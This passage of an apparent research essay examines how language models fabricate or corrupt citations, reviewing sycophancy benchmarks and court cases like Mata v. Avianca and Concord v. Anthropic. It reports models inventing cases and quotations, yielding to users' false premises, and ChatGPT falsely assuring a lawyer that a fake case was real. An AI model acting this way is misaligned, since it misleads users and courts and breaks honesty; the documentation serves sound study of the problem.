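The user's claim had almost no effect on the three commercial models, Grok, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Only Gemini also resisted the source's claim. Among the other open models, OLMo-2 responded about equally to the two claims. The user's claim had 85% as much effect as the source's in Qwen3.5 and 75% as much in OLMo-3.1.

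The comparison somewhat favours the source, because the user was only "pretty sure" and the source was "verified". In all five open models, a tentatively worded source overturned the fewest correct answers and a verified one the most. But in a further test on three open models, the prompt quoted an identical claim and changed only the description of the speaker, and the models still followed the verified expert 20 to 50 points more than the user.

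This suggests that the form of the mistake matters for the lawyer with the half-remembered case. Typing "I think it was 1996" applies the weakest pressure in these tests. Pasting in a memo or an opponent's brief that cites the wrong case may apply much more, because the model can treat the text as a source. Kumar and Chopra found that wrong endorsements in a block of retrieved documents also influenced open models.

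A model that first rejects a false premise can still accept it if the user keeps repeating it. The researchers also used SYCON, a set of conversations in which a user repeats a false premise for several turns. In conversations where the model at first rejected the premise, the five open models later accepted it 25% to 58% of the time. A user who replies "no, I'm sure that case exists" is doing something similar, though the SYCON conversations did not concern citations.

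A more basic reason for caution about the commercial models' good scores is that they got less than 10% of the trivia questions wrong before any pressure. A model that can already produce the right answer has a basis for rejecting the user's mistake. With an obscure appeals case, the model may have learned nothing that conflicts with a name or year the user suggests, so it could simply adopt that detail.

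### Claims that arrive with a citation

Users also supply complete citations and ask about the claims attached to them. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tests this with AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts that pair true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in general knowledge, science, law and medicine. A smaller language model checked each answer for hallucinations, and its results agreed well with human ratings on a sample of 1,500.

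A fabricated citation did the most damage when the claim was true.

| Model | Hallucinated answers on true claims with fabricated citations | Increase over no citation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | +22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 37.3% | +19.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | +15.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | +10.2 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | +3.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | +3.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | +3.2 |

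Khurana and colleagues interpret this as models denying correct facts under the influence of a citation. That would be strange if the models were deferring to the citation, since it supported the fact. They may instead have treated the dubious reference as evidence against the claim. The judge also gave only a yes or no verdict, so the rates do not distinguish answers that denied the fact from those that accepted it but made some other false statement.

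Adding a fabricated citation to a false claim affected the models differently. It reduced hallucinations by 7 to 14 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1, perhaps because the citation prompted closer scrutiny. It increased them by up to about five points in Phi-4 and the two Gemma models, and made almost no difference in DeepSeek. The effect seen in one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for others.

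Real citations also raised the rate on true claims in six of the seven models. Some of that result concerns mismatched citations, though, because the general-knowledge claims came from Wikipedia and had no scholarly references of their own, so they were paired with real papers on unrelated subjects.

The format of a citation made more difference than its prestige. An invented article in an obscure journal had about the same effect as one in a leading journal. Sentences that began with "According to" and a source were among the riskiest formats in five models. A bare surname and year was the safest format in six, and sometimes produced fewer hallucinations than no citation. This is mildly encouraging because people tend to remember a surname and a year, but the models here had to assess a claim and did not have to find the source.

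#### Why law looks both resistant and fragile

In AuthorityBench, adding a citation affected models' responses least when the claim was legal, and the effect was often too small to distinguish from chance. Khurana and colleagues suggest that the distinctive format of legal citations leads models to apply a stricter standard. DeepSeek hallucinated on 7.0% of legal claims with a legal citation and on 35.7% of those with a citation from another field.

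Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect one another, for example whether one act repeals or extends another. Seven models answered them from memory, then with the correct legal texts, and then with altered texts. The altered texts had changes to details such as the date a law took effect or the territory it covered, but did not state the wrong answer outright.

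| Model | From memory | With correct texts | With altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Most of the models did worse with altered texts than random guessing among four options, which would score 25%. The models that scored highest with the correct texts tended to score lowest with the altered ones. The prompt had told the models they could disregard material that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading.

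AuthorityBench attached an author, a venue and a date to a claim, while Molfetta and colleagues changed the content of the law itself. A model that reasons correctly from an altered statute will get the wrong answer, so part of this drop comes from sound reasoning on false evidence. A user who supplies an outdated or inaccurate text still has a problem, because the model is unlikely to notice the error.

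Molfetta and colleagues also conclude that models are more vulnerable in law than in medicine, but their figures strongly support this only for the two GPT-OSS models. The larger one scored 54.8% on medical questions with altered texts and 13.4% on the legal ones. Four of the other five models did worse in medicine than in law.

### How large could the effect be?

None of these studies varied how much of a reference the user supplied while keeping the rest of the request the same, so they do not directly measure how much fabrication those details add. The published rates for false premises or wrong sources cannot be used as a substitute.

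Naboulsi's experiment comes closest to testing mistaken details. When the prompt asked a plain question, the fabrication rate was 25.6 percentage points higher for nonexistent works than for obscure real ones, but the difference shrank to 9.9 points when the prompt also asked for citations. This suggests that a mistaken premise increases fabrication less when a request for citations has already raised it.

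Neither number is an estimate for the Tarrow query, because the questions concerned different works and the rates include base models. The work in question was also entirely imaginary, whereas a lawyer may have only the year wrong. But the same data limit how much users' mistakes can explain. Among the post-trained models, 34.2% of answers to plain questions contained a fabricated citation, and two thirds of the plain questions concerned real works.

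It is uncertain whether correct details from the user make fabrication more or less likely. A model given a complete reference has nothing to invent, and a model given no details can choose a famous case that it can recall. A surname and a year, however, tie the model to one source that it may not be able to produce. Fabrication could therefore rise with the first few details and fall again as the user adds more. Consistent with that initial rise, Zhao and colleagues could match fewer of Claude Sonnet's citations to real papers when they restricted the publication years. But a range of years is a weak clue to any particular paper, and recent papers are harder to recall anyway.

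The answer probably also depends on the model's age. The older models accepted many invented dissents and overrulings, and they often fabricated even without misleading details. The newest commercial models rarely fabricate in a literature review and barely respond to a user's wrong answer to a trivia question. If such a model almost never fabricates on neutral requests, almost any fabrication that appears when the user adds details is due to those details, so even a small effect would be easy to measure.

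A direct test could start with real cases at several levels of prominence. For each one, researchers would write a neutral request for a case, then versions that add one, two or three details, some true and some altered. They would run every version with and without search and sort the answers into the four outcomes. Distinguishing a 10% fabrication rate from a 15% rate would take about 700 queries in each condition, for 80% power at the 5% significance level. A test of this size is feasible, since Liu and colleagues checked more than 8,000 citations for their study of legal drafting.

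## What users had typed in documented cases

Court decisions rarely show what a user typed before a chatbot produced a false citation. Charlotin's public database *AI Hallucination Cases* had collected 1,455 decisions involving hallucinated material by May 2026. Even the tool is often unknown: three of five entries from April to June 2023 list it only as "implied" or "unidentified".

Prompts tend to become public only when a judge demands an explanation. The person explaining may not remember the exact words and has a reason to make the mistake look innocent. The six accounts below therefore show that each route to a false citation occurs, but not how common it is. None of these users reports typing half-remembered details of a source, as the lawyer did in the Tarrow example.

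| Case | What the user gave the model | Evidence of the request |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | A conclusion that needed support | The chat history |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025) | A draft motion that needed cases | The wording of the requests |
| *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) | Notes with a placeholder for a reference | The user's reconstruction from memory |
| *Concord v. Anthropic* (2025) | A link to a real article | A lawyer's sworn description |
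| *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) | Draft briefs to improve | A lawyer's statements to the court |
| Maxim Topaz's journal commentary | A draft to polish | His recollection in an interview |

### A conclusion that needed support

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, planned to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled", the deadline. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was "a super search engine".

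Schwartz later gave the court his chat history. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) quotes the main requests from it. Schwartz described other requests in a sworn declaration, which the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted in its post *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*.

| What Schwartz asked for | What ChatGPT returned |
|---|---|
| "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the convention | General background, a caution that the answer depends on national law, and a statement that bankruptcy does toll the deadline. No cases. |
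| "provide case law in support" of that claim, then "show me specific holdings in federal cases", "show me more cases" and "give me some cases" | Descriptions of invented cases |
| The cases themselves, not just summaries | A "brief excerpt" of each, with a case name, legal analysis and further citations |
| "Is Varghese a real case" | An assurance that it exists and is on Westlaw and LexisNexis |

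In his declaration, Schwartz called his first request "a broader question about tolling", but in it he told ChatGPT to argue one side. ChatGPT still cited no cases until he asked for them. That fits Naboulsi's finding that a citation cue raises fabrication, but the later requests combined the cue with one-sided wording, so their effects cannot be separated in this one conversation. Those requests also presupposed that decisions in his favour existed, and in Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up".

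In the requests that produced the fakes, Schwartz mentioned an airline, a bankruptcy and a treaty but named no cases. ChatGPT made up six cases around these details, all with an airline as the defendant. In *Miller v. United Airlines*, it invented a United bankruptcy in December 1992, the kind of event Schwartz had asked about, and a court ruling on it. Castel found no public record of a United bankruptcy around that time. The airline apparently filed for one in 2002.

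The longest discussion in the judge's order concerns *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The excerpt begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, who was denied boarding on the airline's overbooked flight from Bangkok. Both he and the airline go bankrupt. Two of the three judges named on the panel sit on the Eleventh Circuit, but the third sits on the Fifth. The docket number and the reporter citation belong to two other cases.

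The citations inside *Varghese* have all three faults defined earlier. Some of the cases it cites, such as *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital*, are fabricated. Another, *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, is a real Supreme Court decision and is correctly cited, but it doesn't contain the words that *Varghese* quotes from it.

Two other citations gave the names and volume numbers of real cases but the wrong reporter. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a Supreme Court case in volume 516 of the United States Reports. ChatGPT placed it in volume 516 of the Federal Reporter, third series, and attributed it to the Eleventh Circuit. It also cited *In re BDC 56 LLC* to volume 330 of the Bankruptcy Reporter, when the case is in volume 330 of the Federal Reporter. The correct volume numbers suggest that the model had partly memorised the real citations. Neither real case discusses the bankruptcy rule that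 Schwartz was relying on.

Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the brief on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and Schwartz went back to ChatGPT for them. ChatGPT invented the opinions, and LoDuca filed excerpts from them as proof that the cases existed.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT's assurance about *Varghese* contributed to this. In an affidavit of 25 May, Schwartz wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which implied that he had asked before filing either the brief or the excerpts. In his declaration of 6 June, he said he asked only after the judge's order of 4 May, when he already suspected the answer would be false. If the second account is true, the assurance misled nobody. Castel treated the changing explanations as evidence of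 bad faith when he sanctioned the lawyers.

Schwartz also admitted that he had looked for the full *Varghese* opinion and failed to find it. He told the court he had assumed the case was unpublished or hard to get. The judge did not believe that Schwartz still trusted ChatGPT's cases up to the May order, because by then opposing counsel and the court had also failed to find them.

Asking an AI model to support one side of a legal question is risky if little law supports that side. In *Noland v. Land* (2025), the California Court of Appeal quoted another court's view that hallucinations are more likely when "little to no existing authorities" fit the user's request. This is a judicial observation rather than an experimental result, but Linardon and colleagues' results on less-studied disorders are consistent with it.

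In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a federal case in Wyoming, a lawyer named Ayala was drafting a motion *in limine*, which asks a judge to exclude evidence before trial. He uploaded his draft to an AI platform that his firm had apparently built for its own use. He asked it to add federal case law from Wyoming on the requirements for these motions, then to "add more case law regarding motions in limine". He also asked for a paragraph, with case law, to stop the other side from suggesting that a discarded cigarette had started the fire at issue. Motions *in limine* are routine and there is plenty of real case law on them, so a shortage of real cases is a poor explanation for the fabricated citations.

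The motion, which he filed in January 2025, contained nine case citations, eight of which appeared to be fake, according to *Office of Bar Counsel*, an article on the case. The requests on motions *in limine* asked for cases and then for more cases. Like Schwartz's "show me more cases", they did not tell the model that it could stop if it had no more real ones to offer. But they did not push the model towards a doubtful conclusion or give it false details about a source.

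### A placeholder to fill

Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communication professor who studies misinformation, used GPT-4o to help draft an expert declaration for the state in *Kohls v. Ellison*. The plaintiffs challenged a Minnesota law against using deepfakes, realistic fake videos or recordings, to harm a candidate or influence an election. Hancock's declaration cited two articles that don't exist and named the wrong authors for a third, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion*.

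*Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations*, a post on the technology blog Techdirt, quotes Hancock's sworn explanation. He had outlined the declaration as bullet points in Microsoft Word, typing "[cite]" where he meant to add a reference later. He pasted some of the points into GPT-4o and asked it to "draft a short paragraph" based on them. The paragraphs came back with invented references where the placeholders had been, so he believes the model took his note to himself as a command.

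This added the error and also removed the "[cite]" notes that would have reminded Hancock to add references. He pasted the paragraphs into his document and edited them extensively. Without the notes, he forgot that the references were still missing.

One paragraph can be compared with Hancock's notes for it, as he reconstructed them. His second bullet point was about a recent study in which people had trouble telling real from fake even after someone had revealed the deepfake. The filed declaration, as excerpted on The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a study in which people had this trouble even when they knew that deepfakes exist. These findings differ because people can know that deepfakes exist without knowing that a particular video is one. The paragraph ends by citing "Hwang et al., 2023", where Hancock remembers putting the placeholder. It is impossible to tell whether GPT-4o changed the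 claim or Hancock did while editing.

The references were plausible enough to pass a quick reading. According to Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief*, one invented article was titled "The Influence of Deepfake Videos on Political Attitudes and Behavior" and had supposedly appeared in the *Journal of Information Technology & Politics*. The declaration also included a link that did not work.

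Hancock knew the two articles he had meant to cite. He had co-written one of them, published with Bailenson in 2021, and had cited it two paragraphs earlier in the same declaration. Of the six cases, this comes closest to partial recall, but Hancock knew the whole source and typed none of it. Replacing the placeholder with "Hancock & Bailenson 2021" would have identified the article for GPT-4o, although the model might still have added wrong details.

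Hancock's explanation depends on his memory, and he acknowledged that he could not remember exactly what he had typed. It also covers only the invented articles, not the wrong author names in the third citation. The judge found it "helpful, thorough, and plausible" but still excluded the declaration. If Hancock is right, a six-character note was enough to prompt a citation, even though he did not mean to ask for one. Naboulsi tested only an explicit request, so it is unknown how often such a short cue would have this effect.

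### A real source to format

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a copyright lawsuit brought by music publishers, Anthropic's lawyers gave Claude the correct source and got back a reference with the wrong title and authors. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, had written a declaration about the margin of error to use when sampling rare events. A lawyer at Latham & Watkins searched Google for additional support and found a suitable article in *The American Statistician*.

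Dukanovic, another lawyer at the firm, then gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation, according to *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (Dukanovic, 2025). The table compares the real article with the reference the firm filed, as reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog about AI lawsuits.

| Field | Real article | Reference as filed |
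|---|---|---|
| Authors | Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke | Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel |
| Title | "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events", plus a subtitle | "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data" |
| Journal and year | *The American Statistician*, 2024 | Correct |
| Volume and pages | Volume 78, pages 437–449 | Correct |
| Link | Leads to the article | Correct |

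The filed citation was more accurate than the one Claude produced. According to Dukanovic, Claude gave the right journal, year and link, and the firm's staff corrected the volume and page numbers during their check. They also opened the link and confirmed that the article supported Chen's point. But they missed the two most conspicuous errors, the false title and false authors, and their corrections meant that every other detail would pass a check.

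Claude may have made these errors because it never read the article. The link contains the DOI 10.1080/00031305.2024.2350445, in which the first eight digits after the slash are the journal's serial number and the next four are the year. A model that saw only the link could work out the journal and year, which Claude got right, but would have to guess the title and authors, which Claude got wrong. This explanation remains a guess because Dukanovic's declaration does not establish whether Claude opened the page. If it did, it copied the title and authors incorrectly.

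The formatting introduced two smaller errors that the staff also missed. It changed the source title "Computing Necessary Sample Size" to "Sample Size Estimation" and the company name "Windward Environmental" to "Lower Windward Environmental". Such changes are hard to spot because the new wording is close in meaning or looks like a fuller version of the name, and a user who asks only for formatting has little reason to expect them.

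The two sides disagreed about how to describe the main error. Dukanovic called it "an honest citation mistake and not a fabrication of authority". In Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), the publishers objected that this played down false information in a sworn statement, and they called the authors and title fabricated. Both descriptions are partly right. The model invented the authors and title, but the reference leads to a real article that supports the claim, so it is corrupted rather than fabricated. The court took a middle position, calling the issue serious but "not quite so grave as it at first appeared", according to a passage from its order on the website Libertarian Guide.

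The lawyers in this case had supplied everything needed to identify the source. Their details were correct, and the model did not have to recall an article from a vague description. Even a complete and correct detail, such as a link, helps only if the model uses it to retrieve the document and then copies the record accurately.

### A finished draft to polish

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a lawyer used AI to improve briefs he had drafted himself, and 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. His client, Sylvia Noland, had sued two property owners over her pay and treatment as a leasing agent. She appealed after a California trial judge ruled against her without a trial.

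Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, told the California Court of Appeal that he had written the first drafts and "enhanced" them with ChatGPT. He then ran the results through other AI tools to look for errors and filed them without reading them. Mixon, the appeals court's managing attorney, identifies those tools as Claude, Gemini and Grok in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*.

Most of the cases in the brief were real, unlike those in *Mata*. The brief's main fault was misrepresenting them with quotations that do not appear in the opinions. For example, it quoted *Heckert v. MacDonald* on "frivolous litigation tactics", but that opinion is about whether a real estate broker should pay the other side's legal fees, and it does not contain the words "frivolous" or "tactics". At least one case, *Goldstine v. Liberty Mutual*, appears to be invented.

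Some of the false quotations closely fit Noland's argument. The trial judge had ruled on the defendants' second motion to end the case without a trial, which Noland argued state law barred. A different judge had denied the first motion because they filed it too late, without considering its merits. According to the brief, the court in *Schimmel v. Levin* had held that the bar applies "even when the prior motion was denied on procedural grounds". That would have answered the objection that no judge had considered the merits of the first motion, but *Schimmel* does not mention this type of motion. The California Supreme Court had decided in 2005 that trial judges may reconsider such rulings, so the law was against her.

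This resembles *Mata*, except that the conclusion came from a draft instead of a direct request. If a brief argues for a doubtful rule, a model asked to strengthen the brief may supply a quotation that supports the rule. The court's opinion does not include the drafts or prompts, so it is unclear whether Mostafavi or ChatGPT chose *Schimmel*. Mostafavi admitted in writing that he had relied on AI "to support citation of legal issues", which suggests he wanted help with authorities as well as style.

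A false reference can also get past someone who knows the risk and checks. Maxim Topaz, the first author of the 26-model biomedical test, told 林 (2026) in an interview for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a research crisis in biomedicine?") that he had used an AI chat tool to polish a commentary for a journal. Because he works on AI and knew that models hallucinate, he made a point of checking all the references. He still missed a false one that the tool had inserted, and the journal's editor queried it after several rounds of revision and checking.

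Topaz does not name the tool, quote his request or say when the false reference appeared. He may have asked for changes that could lead the tool to add references. If it added the false one in a late round of polishing, an earlier check could not have caught it. An author who uses AI to edit a text with references would therefore need to compare the reference list before and after each round, even when asking only for style changes.

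## Why lawyers, authors and judges accept citations without checking them

None of the lawyers who signed the filings in *Mata*, *Wadsworth* and *Noland* looked up the false citations before filing, which would have exposed them. Automation bias is one possible reason, but many of the people who let false citations through got them from a colleague and did not know a machine had written them.

### Automation bias in experiments

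Researchers who study automation bias distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A lawyer who cites in a court filing a case that a chatbot invented makes an error of commission, and one who overlooks a contrary decision because the chatbot did not mention it makes an error of omission.

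In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid did not announce, and they followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

Professionals trained to use AI make similar errors. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, and all could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half the doctors. Those doctors averaged about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. The trial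 shows that wrong advice from a model lowers performance, but not that the doctors would have resisted the same advice from a colleague.

The closest experiment on legal work is *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), in which Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with the legal research tool Vincent AI, or without AI. The students left some hallucinations in the work they did with o1-preview. Work done with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, had roughly as many as work done without AI. So the number of errors in the final document depended partly on how many the tool produced. Neither this experiment nor the medical one measured how often people look up a reference.

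### What lawyers told the courts

A judge who finds false citations often orders the lawyers to explain why they should not face sanctions. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, published in September 2025, collects the replies from dozens of American cases. Most often, the lawyers blamed their assistants. In seven of the twelve cases the article covers at length, someone other than the lawyer answering to the court had written the draft or found the citations. Because the lawyers were trying to avoid sanctions, their explanations are better evidence of what they thought a judge would forgive than of what happened.

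A similar review, Ars Technica's *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, found that the most common excuse was that the lawyer didn't know AI had helped draft the filing. Lawyers who gave this excuse usually blamed a subordinate. One in Texas blamed his client, and the court had to put her on the witness stand.

Some of the lawyers had read what their assistants gave them. A Florida lawyer with no experience of appeals took one on for free and hired a freelance paralegal to draft the brief. He read and finalized the draft but did not look at the authorities it cited. Reading a brief this way can expose problems in the argument and the prose, but it will rarely show that a cited case does not exist.

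Other lawyers misunderstood the tool. Schwartz said in *Mata* that he thought ChatGPT was a search engine. That mistake has become easier to make since search engines added AI answers. A California lawyer in the Ars Technica review said he had mistaken Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results, for the results themselves. In one of 404 Media's New York cases, a clerk said she had researched the brief on Google. The lawyer who reviewed the draft did not check the citations, and attributed this mainly to her husband's recent death.

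Trusting a legal-research brand is a more reasonable mistake, since these products are supposed to work from real cases. Mealey's' *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) reports that eight fake citations in a Pennsylvania motion came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools". In the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Milton Robinson Teletor Cojom v. Roblen, LLC* (2025), the source was Descrybe.AI, another legal-research product. A lawyer in Washington, D.C. told the court that he had never had a problem with Lexis's AI assistant and had ignored its warning to double-check citations. This resembles the flight experiment, where the aid was also usually right.

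Courts cannot always test such claims. A Louisiana lawyer said she had verified her citations with Westlaw Precision, without realizing that it included AI and could generate fictitious authority. She could not produce the search history because the colleague who had found the citations had been suspended from practice.

Many of the explanations involve time pressure. An Indiana lawyer had three days to file a brief and handed the drafting to a paralegal. A Michigan firm said that its internet connection failed near a midnight deadline, while staff were assembling about 1,500 pages of exhibits, and that it made mistakes in its usual checks. In *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), a lawyer named Mayeaux believed the government was about to remove his client from the country and used ChatGPT to draft an emergency request to stop it. He had never used generative AI before, but he knew it could invent legal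 authority, and he still did not fully check the citations.

His case and a 2026 order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio both suggest that ignorance is not the whole problem. In the Ohio case, two lawyers, Hewitt and Scott, had promised a judge that they would make sure all future citations were accurate. A filing they made days later brought them back before the same judge.

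Some lawyers deny responsibility or obscure what happened. One in New York said that malware and an intruder had affected his computer, and that he "was shocked" to find that the cases in the filed document were not the ones he had put in. He also said he had used "Westlaw supported by Google Co-Pilot", although Copilot is a Microsoft product. According to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing* (2026), a magistrate judge found that a federal prosecutor in North Carolina had made "false or misleading statements" about how invented quotations got into a filing. In the Delaware Court of Chancery case *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, lawyers corrected a brief by deleting the quotation marks around fabricated quotations but left the fabricated propositions in place.

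### Five signatures on one brief

In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. When several lawyers sign, each of them should therefore have made that inquiry. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, five lawyers signed two briefs and none of them checked the citations.

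Lexos was suing the retailer Overstock over patents on changing the appearance of a cursor on a website. Overstock asked the court to exclude testimony from Lexos's technical expert, who had left out half of the agreed definition of "cursor image". Sandeep Seth, a lawyer with over thirty years' experience, drafted Lexos's response and asked ChatGPT for cases that suited the facts. For a second draft, he told it to act as a judge and write an order rejecting Overstock's request, with supporting case law.

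The cases ChatGPT supplied closely fitted the dispute. The brief quoted *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan* as holding that a court should not exclude an expert merely for using an incorrect definition. The quotation is invented, and in the real case the appeals court upheld the exclusion of testimony for that reason. Another case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, does not exist, and its docket number belonged to a Social Security appeal that had been before the judge now reading the brief. The brief also quoted real words from *Daubert*, the leading Supreme Court decision on expert evidence, but attributed them to a different case. An experienced reader might have recognized the wording and felt reassured.

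The five lawyers gave these accounts of what they did.

| Lawyer | Role | What he did with the briefs | His explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seth | Outside co-counsel | Drafted one and part of the other, using ChatGPT | He meant to check the citations and may have thought he already had |
| Doell | Associate at the lead firm | Drafted other sections; made small edits to Seth's work | Nobody expected him to review a senior lawyer's case law |
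| Kula | Senior counsel at the lead firm | Read neither | Seth had overall responsibility; the firm bans AI |
| Joe | Lead attorney and head of the firm | Read neither | The firm bans AI, and he had no reason to think Seth had used it |
| Cooper | Local counsel in Kansas | Read both on the day they were due, then filed them | Nothing looked suspicious, and he relied on Seth and Doell |

The judge found that all five had violated Rule 11, because a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check, but imposed no further sanction on Doell. Seth had told no one he had used ChatGPT. His mother and aunt were both dying at the time, and the judge noted that Seth could have asked the court for an extension or his co-counsel for help.

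Kula and Joe treated their firm's ban as a reason to trust Seth, but the ban did not cover him because he worked at another firm. A ban also gives a reviewer no evidence that citations are real, even when it covers the person who supplied them.

Cooper's account best explains how a conscientious reader can miss a fabricated citation. In an earlier filing in the same case, he had noticed an incomplete citation, found the decision and corrected the reference, so he could check a citation when it looked wrong. Citations fabricated by language models rarely look wrong, because the models have learned the layout of a citation far better than its content. Checking only the citations that look odd works for catching typing errors, but it will miss most fabrications.

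Lawyers from other states must often file through local counsel, who may receive the finished document with little time to check it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware case in which local counsel received a brief at the last minute. The judge found him and two other lawyers in breach but fined only the other two. In a Mississippi case, out-of-state lawyers on both sides used AI without verifying the results. According to Lowering the Bar's *It Was Only a Matter of Time*, the two local lawyers, who knew nothing about the AI, made essentially the same error by not reviewing what other humans had given them.

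The opposing side has the strongest motive to check citations. Overstock's lawyers did, and they listed the false ones in their reply months before the judge noticed the problem. Opponents do not always check. The ABA Journal reports that in *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minneapolis court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked the other side's citations to nonexistent cases. The court objected to being left as the "last line of defense".

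### False citations in rulings and awards

Trial judges in the United States often ask a lawyer, usually on the winning side, to draft the order that announces their decision. A false citation in the draft can then become part of the ruling. This happened in the case of Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence for murder in Georgia and had asked for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to write briefs opposing the request and a proposed order denying it, and did not check any of the citations it generated. The trial court issued an order that Leslie had largely prepared.

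Payne appealed. At the hearing in March 2026, the Chief Justice of Georgia told Leslie that the order cited at least five cases that did not exist and at least five more that did not support the point (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). According to Land's (2026) opinion in *Payne v. State*, the justices asked whether those citations were in the version she had submitted, and she answered that she did not believe so and that the order had been revised. The justices pointed out that the same cases appeared in her own briefs. Nine days later she admitted that she had not verified the AI's citations.

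The Georgia Supreme Court cancelled the order and told the trial court to write a new one without help from either side's lawyers. The opinion does not establish what checking, if any, the trial judge had done. The court urged trial courts to review proposed orders carefully because a lawyer may have used AI to prepare them.

The justices disagreed about how much responsibility Leslie's superiors should bear. The majority admonished the whole district attorney's office because Leslie had filed the briefs on its behalf. Justice LaGrua, joined by one colleague, objected that the District Attorney "must be able to trust and rely upon her staff". LaGrua has a point, since the head of a large office can't check every citation personally. But that trust can rest on a procedure, such as a record that someone opened each case, as well as on the lawyers' good character.

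Arbitrators, who decide disputes privately in place of a court, can make the same mistake. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Superior Court of Quebec considered an arbitrator's award (ruling) against the operator of a care residence. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the award cited three nonexistent court cases, a fake academic article, a nonexistent arbitral award and a real labour tribunal decision that did not support the point.

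The court annulled the award because of how the arbitrator had reached his conclusion, but rejected the argument that the award's substance was contrary to public policy. According to Daily Jus' *No Delegation of Judgment* (2026), the arbitrator had improperly delegated his power to decide by failing to verify AI-generated legal reasoning. The Kansas judge had applied much the same principle to lawyers who relied on a colleague.

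Two US federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 after parties pointed out errors. Neals (2025), one of the two and a judge in New Jersey, wrote in a letter that a law-student intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of both his chambers and the intern's law school. His opinion had been public for three weeks when the defendants' lawyers wrote to him. Grassley (2025), the senator who questioned both judges, listed the lawyers' complaints: the opinion misstated the outcomes of cases, attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them, and attributed statements to the defendants that they denied making. These complaints mainly concern misrepresented sources, not fabricated citations.

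Wingate (2025) explained in a letter that a law clerk in Mississippi had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help draft a temporary restraining order. The court replaced the order three days after issuing it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that, between them, the two judges' rulings also misquoted state law and referred to people who were not involved in the case.

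Both judges wrote that their chambers normally put every draft through several levels of review, including cite-checking software, and that staff had posted an early draft by mistake. If so, the citations were never reviewed, rather than reviewed and wrongly approved. Neither letter explains how staff came to post an unreviewed draft.

### Was this ordinary carelessness?

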